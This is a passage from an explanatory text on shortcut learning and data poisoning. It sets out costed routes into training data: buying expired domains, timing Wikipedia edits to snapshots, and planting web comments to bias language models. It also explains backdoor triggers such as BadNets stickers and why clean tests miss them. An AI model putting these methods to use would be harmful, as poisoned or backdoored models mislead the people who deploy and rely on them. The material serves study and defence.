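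A test set that breaks the suspected link can expose a shortcut. The test could move the stars and moons to new positions, or include photographs of cows on beaches. Adding such images to the training set also makes the shortcut less useful. Sometimes the designer can rule out a shortcut in advance. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position rule, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image.

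### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two runs of the same training procedure may produce models with the same test score, even though only one of them relies on a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training set (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

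A regression with two features shows how this happens. Let $x_1$ be the genuine feature and $x_2$ the shortcut, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct answer be $y=x_1$. In the collected data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so the model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ makes no errors whenever $w_1+w_2=1$. If $x_2$ is unrelated to $x_1$ in use, the mean squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_1x_1+w_2x_2-x_1)^2\big] = 2w_2^2.$$

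Because the two features are identical in training, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If training starts from $w_1=0.3$ and $w_2=-0.3$, it ends at 0.8 and 0.2, with an error in use of 0.08. Swapping the starting values swaps the final weights. Both models have perfect training and test scores, but the second has an error in use of 1.28, which is worse than always predicting zero.

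D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep learning systems of the kind companies deploy, including ones for image recognition, language and medical prediction. They trained each system several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed used to set the starting weights. The copies had nearly the same test scores. The researchers then ran stress tests, each designed to check a particular behaviour that matters in use, and found evidence in every application that the copies behaved differently.

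The spread between copies also helps to diagnose the problem. Suppose in the example above $x_1$ contains measurement error, while $x_2$ matches the correct answer exactly in the collected data. The lowest test error then requires putting all the weight on the shortcut, $x_2$, so with enough data every copy relies on it and they all fail in the same way in use. A high test score now conflicts with good behaviour in use, so a developer has to either remove the shortcut and accept a lower test score, or collect data from several settings where the shortcut doesn't always hold. If the copies differ, the developer can choose one that passes the stress tests, and this need not lower test accuracy.

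D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The first scores the model separately on groups such as cows on grass and cows elsewhere. The second uses data that differ from the training set in a known way, such as photographs from a different camera. The third changes one thing in an input, such as the background behind a cow, and checks whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't.

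Stress tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for, so passing them doesn't prove that a model is free of shortcuts. Like any other test set, they can also become less reliable with reuse. If a developer retrains a model with hundreds of seeds and keeps the copy with the best stress-test score, that score will be partly due to luck, and she needs fresh stress-test examples to measure the copy she chose.

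## How attackers reach the training data, and what they want

Unlike the shortcuts in the previous section, which got into the data by accident, data poisoning is deliberate. The harm it can do depends on what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks in a similar way, but much of their vocabulary comes from computer security, and some of their terms cover slightly different things.

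### Goals

Attackers use indiscriminate poisoning to lower a model's overall accuracy. A competitor might want a rival's spam filter to misfile so much mail that customers abandon it. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because it stops people from getting reliable service. Their availability category also includes attacks that don't tamper with the training data, such as queries that make a model waste energy and time.

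Targeted poisoning is meant to make the model err on particular inputs and work normally on all others. The 501 lookalike invoices described earlier were an attack of this kind, aimed at one supplier's mail. A backdoor makes the model err whenever an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small sticker in a photograph. The attacker needs access twice, first to the training data to plant the backdoor and later to an input to add the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues group targeted and backdoor poisoning together as integrity violations.

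The attacker's goal affects how easily the model's owner will notice the attack. Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up as a drop in test accuracy. An attack that causes errors in only 0.1% of cases can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance.

### Access and knowledge

Some attackers can change only labels. A paid annotator, for example, decides whether a picture shows a cat but doesn't choose the picture. Others can add examples but can't change the existing ones. Someone who can edit the dataset has the most power, because each altered example also removes a genuine one. In the invoice attack, outnumbering 500 correct labels took 501 added examples, but an attacker who could change the existing labels would need to change only 251.

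"Clean-label" poisoning usually means that every manipulated example still carries a label that looks correct. Vassilev and colleagues instead use the term for any attack in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. If an attacker replaces a picture captioned "a cat" with a picture of a dog but has no control over the caption, the attack fits their definition, even though anyone who looks at the pair will see that they don't match.

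A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the type of model and its settings, while a black-box attacker has almost none. The all-knowing adversary of Kearns and Li is the extreme white-box case. An attacker in between, who may know only the type of model or have similar data, can train a substitute model, design poison that works on it, and hope the poison also works on the real model. Adding examples with wrong labels takes very little knowledge, but lowering a model's overall accuracy this way may take a great many examples.

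### Ways into a dataset

Crowdsourced labelling gives strangers direct influence over labels, but a majority vote limits what a few of them can do. If the platform randomly assigns five annotators to each image and an attacker runs 10% of the accounts, the attacker will hold a majority on only about 0.9% of images. If annotators can pick their own tasks, the attacker's accounts can all pick the same images and outvote the other annotators.

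User feedback is a more open route. A spam filter that learns from its users' "spam" and "not spam" buttons gets labels from anyone who can open an account. Spammers can also send mail to their own accounts, so they control both the example and its label.

Organisations that reuse other people's data or models take on whatever is in them. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes attackers who use a trusted name in a data repository and modify an existing dataset. It adds that standard safety procedures cover neither these attackers nor insiders. An insider may be able to change the data, labels and training code, and may know which checks the organisation runs.

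A downloaded pretrained model can be poisoned even if its new owner's data are clean, and further training doesn't always remove the fault. The model may have learned from poisoned data, or someone may have changed its parameters directly, and it can be hard for the new owner to tell which happened. Vassilev and colleagues call direct changes model poisoning and treat them separately from data poisoning. Model poisoning is also a risk in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server.

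### Renting part of an image collection

Until 2023, much of the research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would do that.

Publishers often can't distribute very large image collections as files, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Instead, they release a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. But when the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because later users see different data from what the publisher saw.

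They calculated that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for under $60 a year. These would be the cheapest images, which may not be useful, because the captions are fixed in the published list and an attacker has to find images whose captions suit the attack.

To test whether this was enough to affect a model, the researchers allowed a budget of $1,000 for domains with suitable captions. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of the collection and trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to get a chosen image flagged as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

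They also checked whether people still downloaded such collections. For each of ten collections, they bought six expired domains and logged incoming requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned only an error message, so they poisoned no data.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used this attack. In one collection of about three million images, a single domain had changed hands and was serving different pictures, but these were only advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in a sample of domains from LAION-400M, though a search of two collections can't rule out attacks on others.

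The exposure has since fallen only partly. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the ten collections added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. Two others already had them. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check hashes. This protects only people who use it, and it also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Three collections released after the research first appeared had no hashes, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, still calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

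### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are copies of the whole encyclopaedia that it publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But if the edit is live when the article is copied, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it a minute later.

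Wikipedia copied its articles into snapshots in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. From records of past edits, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would reach a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker from poisoning close to 6.5% of all articles.

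The researchers reported the weakness to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and its staff acknowledged it. One proposed remedy was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They don't report that Wikipedia has made this change.

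### Comments on other people's pages

Most of the text used to train large language models comes from broad crawls of the web, and an outsider can't know which pages a developer will keep. An attacker could instead post comments on a very large number of pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would put a comment into a training set:

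$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment survives text extraction}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues think automated posting could achieve. They also note that 0.13% of pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training set.

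That comparison makes the attack look larger than it is. To reach 0.13% of pages, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments. The planted text averaged 37.5 words, so its share of all the text would be much smaller. The first factor, the share of pages with comments, is probably too high as well, since it includes pages where a login or a moderator would stop a stranger. The researchers also replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages, which they ran through the usual extraction and filtering, rather than posting on live sites.

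Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they didn't work as a way into the training data, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include an ad's main content.

An attacker who reaches the training data may still have little influence on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small language models on text that included made-up opinions favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and the models became more likely to favour that company. Further training on clean conversations weakened the effect, and more so in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the trend continues in commercial models.

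### Reported attacks

All the results so far are demonstrations, in which researchers attacked their own models or calculated what an attacker could do. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) remarked that there were "almost no 'real' attacks" despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning. The cases most often cited as real vary in how well they fit the definition of data poisoning.

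Vassilev and colleagues report several large-scale campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious mail would get through. Google updated the filter continuously, so training data were a plausible route. The report describes only attempts and gives no error rates from before and after. Attacks of this type seem to be common. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), then head of Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that the type of data poisoning he and his colleagues saw most was "model skewing", in which attackers try to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and rejects. His account is first-hand evidence that people try to poison deployed classifiers, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

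VirusTotal collects suspicious files and antivirus programs' verdicts on them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the security organisation MITRE recorded an incident in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to get that family misclassified. The attacker supplied the files and antivirus programs supplied the labels, so the incident fits Vassilev and colleagues' definition of clean-label poisoning. They do not say how much any classifier changed.

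Microsoft released the chatbot **Tay** on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist messages. Vassilev and colleagues call this the first real-world poisoning attack and say that Tay learned from users in real time. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that users got some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no change to the model. Tay also wrote offensive messages of its own, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes a progression from parroting to generating them. Poisoning could explain that progression, but a chatbot can also pick up offensive language from the current conversation without any training. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a "vulnerability" but didn't disclose exactly what it was, so it remains uncertain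 whether the attackers poisoned Tay's training data.

Vassilev and colleagues stress that in all three cases the attackers acted after the models were released and relied on them continuing to learn. Attackers cannot do this to a model trained once on a fixed dataset, although its developers may well collect new data for the next version.

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. Some observers suspect that the sites exist mainly to influence language models. Chatbots have repeated some of the network's claims, but they may have found the articles through a live web search, which can change an answer without changing the model. To show that training on the articles changed a model, researchers would need to compare it with a similar model trained without them.

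**Nightshade** is a free tool that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024. Artists use it to alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are hard for people to see but are meant to teach image generators false associations, such as between the word "dog" and pictures of cats. The aim is to make it costly for companies to train on art without permission. The tool is intended to work through training data, but its download count doesn't show how many altered pictures reached a training set or survived its filters. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that Nightshade changed a commercial image generator. An outsider would find this very hard to show, because the most direct test is to retrain the generator without the altered pictures.

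## Poisoning that lowers accuracy across the board

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse on ordinary cases. The number of poisoned examples needed depends mainly on the loss function and on the values an attacker can submit. One example can ruin some regression models, while researchers who attack deep networks typically add more than a thousand.

### One example against a hundred

Suppose a training set has 100 examples, all with $x=1$ and $y=1$, and the model is a line through the origin with slope $b$. Least squares gives

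$$b = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{100}{100} = 1.$$

An attacker adds one example with $x=10$ and $y=-10$. The numerator falls to 0 and the denominator rises to 200, so the slope becomes 0 and the model predicts 0 for every input.

Fitting a single example gives a slope of $y/x$, and least squares on the full set averages these slopes with weights $x^2$. The poisoned example has a slope of −1 and a weight of 100, equal to the total weight of the genuine examples.

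Statisticians call this kind of influence leverage. It is the "self-influence" from the section on overfitting, or how strongly a label affects the model's prediction for its own example. Here it equals $x_i^2/\sum_j x_j^2$, which is 0.5 for the poisoned example and 0.005 for each genuine one. Leverage in least squares depends only on the inputs, so the attacker needs an unusual input as well as a wrong label. More genuine data doesn't prevent the attack if inputs are unlimited. One poisoned example at $x=1{,}000$ and $y=-1{,}000$ also brings the slope to 0 in a training set with a million genuine examples. But if the owner rejects values outside the range −1 to 1, the attacker needs 100 poisoned examples to bring the slope to 0 in the original training set.

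A median is much harder to move than a mean. The median of the 101 suggested slopes is still 1, and it stays there until the attacker has added at least as many examples as there are genuine ones.

Changing the loss can help too, but some changes protect only against extreme labels. Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error keeps the slope at 1 even if the attacker changes the label at $x=10$ to minus a million. But an example's influence still grows with its input, and one at $x=200$ and $y=-200$ changes the slope to −1. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) restates a general result from robust statistics that one point can move the fit without limit under any convex loss that grows without bound.

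A capped loss avoids this. If any squared error above 1 counts as exactly 1, the poisoned example can add at most 1 to the total loss at slope 1, while moving the slope by more than 0.1 would add more than 1 to the loss on the 100 genuine examples. So no single example can shift the best slope by more than 0.1. However, a capped loss can have several local minima, which makes the best one harder to find, and it also ignores unusual genuine examples.

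### The attacker's optimisation problem

With one input and one coefficient, the attacker can work out the best poisoned example by hand. For larger models, researchers state the task as a two-level optimisation problem. If $D$ is the genuine training set, $D_p$ the poisoned examples and $V$ a set of clean examples for measuring the damage, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V, \hat f) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat f = \arg\min_{f\in F} L(D\cup D_p, f).$$

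In the inner problem, a learner who doesn't know about the attack trains a model as usual. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses data to make that trained model as bad as possible. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) explains that this takes a lot of computation because each candidate example requires training the model again.

The attacker can take a shortcut with simpler models. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the minimum, and it must still be zero after a poisoned example moves slightly and the model adjusts. The attacker can use this condition to calculate how the parameters respond to the move, shift the example in the direction that raises the error on $V$ fastest, and repeat.

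Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this method on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its boundary depends only on training examples at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side, so a well-placed example can move the boundary a lot. The researchers trained the classifier on 100 images to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each attack began with a mislabelled image, and adjusting its pixels did much more damage than the wrong label alone.

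These were example runs, and results varied widely when Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with different samples. They also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, an assumption they call generally unrealistic. One image was about 1% of the 100 training images, so the result doesn't show that one image could have the same effect on a large training set.

In regression, the attacker can choose any number as a label. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked linear models that predicted house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They optimised the poisoned inputs and labels together, keeping every value within the range of the genuine data. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its original value.

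Optimising the labels as well as the inputs could make an attack much more damaging. With 20% of the house-price training set poisoned, an attack adapted from classification gave a mean squared error of 0.054, while the best new attack gave 0.369. The attacks worked less well on the loan data, which a linear model fitted poorly even before poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that when the genuine data lie close to the model, poisoned examples stand further from the genuine data and so have more effect.

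For warfarin, 20% poison changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. The median original dose was 30 mg a week, so a 139% change is about 42 mg. With 8% poison, the median change was still 75%. A model made these predictions from existing records, and no patient received the doses.

The attacker didn't need the real training data. When Jagielski and colleagues designed the poison on a substitute sample, the resulting error was usually similar to that of the original attack, though it ranged from about half to nearly twice as much. A faster attack that used only the mean and covariance of the data, plus some queries to the model, was usually somewhat weaker.

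Robust losses did not reliably stop these attacks. Huber regression, a standard robust method, uses squared error for small mistakes and a loss that grows only linearly for large ones. On the house data, poisoning raised the error of ridge regression 60-fold, and the error of Huber regression was 3.3 times higher still. Such methods are designed for isolated outliers, but the poisoned examples resembled genuine ones and all shifted the model in the same direction. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, later noted that most poisoning research still concerned classification, even though regression is also used to control industrial systems and manage power supply.

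Attackers can use a rule of thumb instead of solving the two-level problem, but the poison may then be easier to spot. Gulciftci and Gursoy studied an attack that creates examples typical of one class and labels them as the other. The examples clustered so tightly that two simple distance checks found all of them in tests on two image collections, with no false alarms. The researchers had designed the checks for this attack.

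### Random wrong labels

The simplest attack changes labels at random. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested it on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label and measured accuracy on clean test images.

| Data and model | Accuracy with clean labels | With 20% wrong labels |
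|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% |

The linear models lost 5 to 7 percentage points, while the random forest lost less than one. A likely reason is that a random forest averages many trees, which reduces the variance caused by random label errors. With 20% of labels wrong, most similar digits also still have the correct label, as in the spam example when the clerks made random mistakes. The linear models had 784 pixel weights per class and only 8,000 training images, so they could more easily fit the wrong labels. Khan and Abusaqer didn't test this explanation.

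The small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Each test set had 2,000 images, so an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and every result comes from a single random seed. The support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST even lost more accuracy with 10% wrong labels than with 20%. The larger losses of the linear models are harder to attribute to chance, but measuring how much they vary would take repeated runs.

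A random forest's resistance to random errors doesn't protect it from every attack, since the same forests learned a planted trigger almost perfectly. Even an attacker who can change only labels can choose which ones to change. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the label changes that most increase a support vector machine's error.

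### Why deep networks take many poisoned examples

Lu and colleagues asked how much poison it takes to make training produce a particular bad model. Training can end at that model only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel there, so the poison has to pull the parameters toward the model as hard as the clean data pull them away. With squared error, a single example's gradient can be arbitrarily large. In the opening example, one point at $x=10$ and $y=-30$ is enough to give a slope of −1.

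Logistic regression limits this pull. Write each label as $y=1$ or $y=-1$, let $w$ be the parameters of the bad model, and let $t=y\,(w\cdot x)$. This number is positive when the bad model agrees with the example's label, and it grows with the model's confidence. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-t})$. If $g$ is the average gradient of the clean data at $w$ and there are $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples for each clean one, then the gradients can cancel along the direction of $w$ only if

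$$w\cdot g = \varepsilon \times \text{average of } \frac{t}{1+e^{t}} \text{ over the poisoned examples}.$$

A poisoned example that the bad model gets wrong has a negative $t$ and pulls the wrong way. One that it gets right with great confidence hardly pulls at all, because the loss is nearly flat there. The fraction is never larger than about 0.28, so the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{w\cdot g}{0.28}.$$

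Suppose 100 clean examples have $x=1$ and the label $y=1$, and the attacker wants $w=-1$. Then $w\cdot g$ is 0.73, and the attacker needs at least 263 poisoned examples, compared with one for least squares.

However, the bound applies to reaching a chosen set of parameters, not to lowering accuracy. A model with $w=-0.005$ makes the same wrong predictions with less confidence, and a single example at $x=200$ with the label −1 is enough to produce roughly that model. Lu and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST. Halving the parameters of their target model left that model's accuracy unchanged, but an attack with 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones then lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 44 points instead of 23. So the attacker needs many examples only if the inputs are also limited. With inputs between −1 and 1, reversing the predictions in the small example takes more than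 100 poisoned examples.

For a neural network, Lu and colleagues apply a similar condition to the last layer. This condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the gradients of the other layers must cancel too. They first damaged each network's parameters directly, then searched for images that would make training produce those damaged parameters. For ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, the two-class formula gives a threshold of 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. The minimum they prove for ten classes is only 33 per 100, but they used the two-class formula because it matched their experiments better.

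The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for different numbers of poisoned images per 100 clean ones.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | 3 per 100 | 10 per 100 | 100 per 100 | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 70.87 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
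| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

The attack did considerable damage well below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, 3 poisoned images per 100 lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 for one of the strongest earlier attacks. Using as many poisoned images as clean ones lowered it by only 4.6 points more. The bound therefore helps explain why a small amount of poison can't fully reproduce the target model, but it doesn't guarantee that a small amount is harmless.

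The conditions in these experiments also favoured the attacker. Lu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network design and the clean training data, and their search could give pixels values outside the range of the clean images. When they kept the poisoned MNIST images within that range, the loss of accuracy at 3 per 100 fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network and by about half for logistic regression.

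Large networks may also resist this kind of poisoning for a reason the bound doesn't cover. They can fit a wrong label while hardly changing their predictions elsewhere, as described in the section on interpolation. Poisoned examples lower overall accuracy only if they change predictions on ordinary inputs, so they may have little effect on a network that simply memorises them.

### How easily the owner can notice

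Indiscriminate poisoning can lower test accuracy by far more than chance would explain. With 2,000 clean test examples, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the logistic regression's 7-point loss on MNIST is about ten standard errors. But the owner needs a baseline to notice the drop. If a first model scores 83%, its owner may not suspect the data, because the model could simply be underfitting.

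The test examples also need to be clean. If the owner sets aside a random part of a poisoned collection for testing, carefully designed poison can hide some of the damage. Suppose 20% of the collection is poisoned and the model gives the attacker's labels on all of it. If the model is right on 80% of genuine cases, it will score 84% on the test set.

An attacker can also spread the damage over time if the model keeps learning from new data. A drop in accuracy of half a percentage point looks like chance when measured on 2,000 test examples, but ten updates that each do this lower accuracy by 5 points. An owner who compares each version only with the previous one could miss the decline. Comparing the latest version with the first on the same clean examples would probably reveal it.

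## Poisoning that plants a chosen error

Targeted poisoning and backdoors, unlike indiscriminate poisoning, barely change a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants the model to pass its tests, be deployed, and fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

### Learning two rules at once

The bottom right corner of MNIST's digit images is always dark. Suppose an attacker brightens one pixel there in some pictures of a 7 and labels them "0". A model can fit these examples by adding a large bonus to the score for "0" whenever that pixel is bright. This doesn't affect its predictions on genuine images, where the pixel is dark, whereas changing how it classifies 7s in general would make it mislabel thousands of genuine ones. The training loss is therefore lowest when the model classifies genuine digits correctly and also labels the altered images "0".

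*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that ordinary neural networks learn both to classify clean images correctly and to give the attacker's label to images with a trigger. The researchers added copies of training images with a bright pixel as the trigger and a false label, and tested all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% error of a network trained without the poisoned images. The poisoned networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of images with the trigger.

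In a harder version, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one up. Adding a fixed bonus to one label's score can't do this, so the network had to recognise the digit and then change its answer. It did so on more than 99% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded only to the trigger.

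The researchers then attacked a system that finds and classifies US traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and they labelled stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a yellow square, the network misread 90.3% of these stop signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network misread it with 95% confidence.

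A sticker can also cause errors in a network trained on clean data, so measuring the effect of the poisoning requires comparing the two networks. In another version of the attack, where stickers triggered random wrong labels, they lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90% to 82% and the poisoned network's to 1.3%.

The attacker in these experiments could do more than tamper with data. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network, so the attacker controlled the whole training process. In some of the digit attacks, the researchers had to change the step size or batch size to get the network to fit the poisoned data. Later experiments show that an attacker can succeed without controlling the training process.

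A backdoor can also survive when a new owner retrains part of the network. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on clean Swedish signs. This made the backdoor much weaker, but the network's accuracy was still only 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 74.9% on clean signs. For a network that was never poisoned, the figures were 70.2% and 72.7%.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

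Khan and Abusaqer also planted backdoors in the simple classifiers they had tested with random wrong labels, described in the previous section. They put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of some training images and labelled those images as class 0. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigned to class 0 after the square was added. The table shows the results with 5% of the training images poisoned.

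| Data and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.80% | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.30% | 96.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 76.15% | 99.28% |
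| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.55% | 99.22% |

With 10% and 20% poison, attack success was also between 96.67% and 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.15 points in 17 of the 18 experiments, and by 3.3 points in the other. With 2,000 test images, most of these changes could be due to chance. The number of false labels affects clean accuracy much less here than whether the mislabeled images carry the square. When 20% of the MNIST training images had a false label and the square, logistic regression lost 0.25 points of accuracy, compared with 7 points for random wrong labels.

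A clean test set contains no images with the trigger. However large the set is, a poisoned model will get the same score on it as an unpoisoned one if the two agree on every image without the trigger. To detect the planted error, the owner would have to test images with the trigger, which means knowing or guessing what it is. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels fits into an MNIST image in 676 positions. If each of its nine pixels can be black or white, there are about 346,000 possibilities, and a trigger can be any size or shape.

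Checking accuracy for each class sometimes gives a hint of poisoning. When the sticker in the traffic sign experiment was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on clean signs fell by only 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The yellow square had a smaller effect, and an owner without a network trained on clean data for comparison wouldn't know what accuracy to expect.

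### A planted shortcut

A trigger is a shortcut, like the grass in the cow photographs, except that an attacker planted it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is impossible to tell a trigger from a natural feature in a dataset without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats. The labels were still correct, and a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph. Models trained on these pictures then tended to classify other things in hats as cats. In the second, they used unmodified training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers can likewise make a model trained on CIFAR-10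 answer "deer".

As with the supplier's invoices, the same pictures of cats in hats could come from an attacker or from owners who like dressing up their cats. An algorithm can't distinguish these cases from the pictures alone, so any method for finding backdoors must make a further assumption.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, let $g(k)$ be a model's average confidence in the given label on examples with a certain feature, when $k$ other training examples have that feature. The strength at $k$ is

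$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the effect of adding one more such example. If a backdoor works, $g$ is low without poison and high with all of it, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. A natural feature could be stronger still. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that it would then make a better trigger than the attacker's own, so a defender would have no reason to look for the attacker's first. That answer makes sense if the aim is to remove whatever an attacker could exploit. It is less convincing if the aim is to find tampering, since their own example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, where each new picture quickly improves accuracy.

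They tested the assumption on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each on random parts of the data. In seven, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 97%. In the eighth, 5% of the images were poisoned and the AUC was only 61%. Models trained on half the data had already learned the backdoor fully, so adding one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. With smaller random samples, the AUC rose to 99%. These results show only that the trigger affected the poisoned images and not the others, which is weaker evidence than comparing the trigger's strength directly with that of every natural feature.

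### Why a stronger trigger can make a weaker attack

An attacker can make the trigger in the training data as strong as they like, but the trigger they use on the trained model may be limited in strength. A sticker on a stop sign can't be too big, for example. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when the strength of the later trigger is fixed and only the strength of the training trigger varies.

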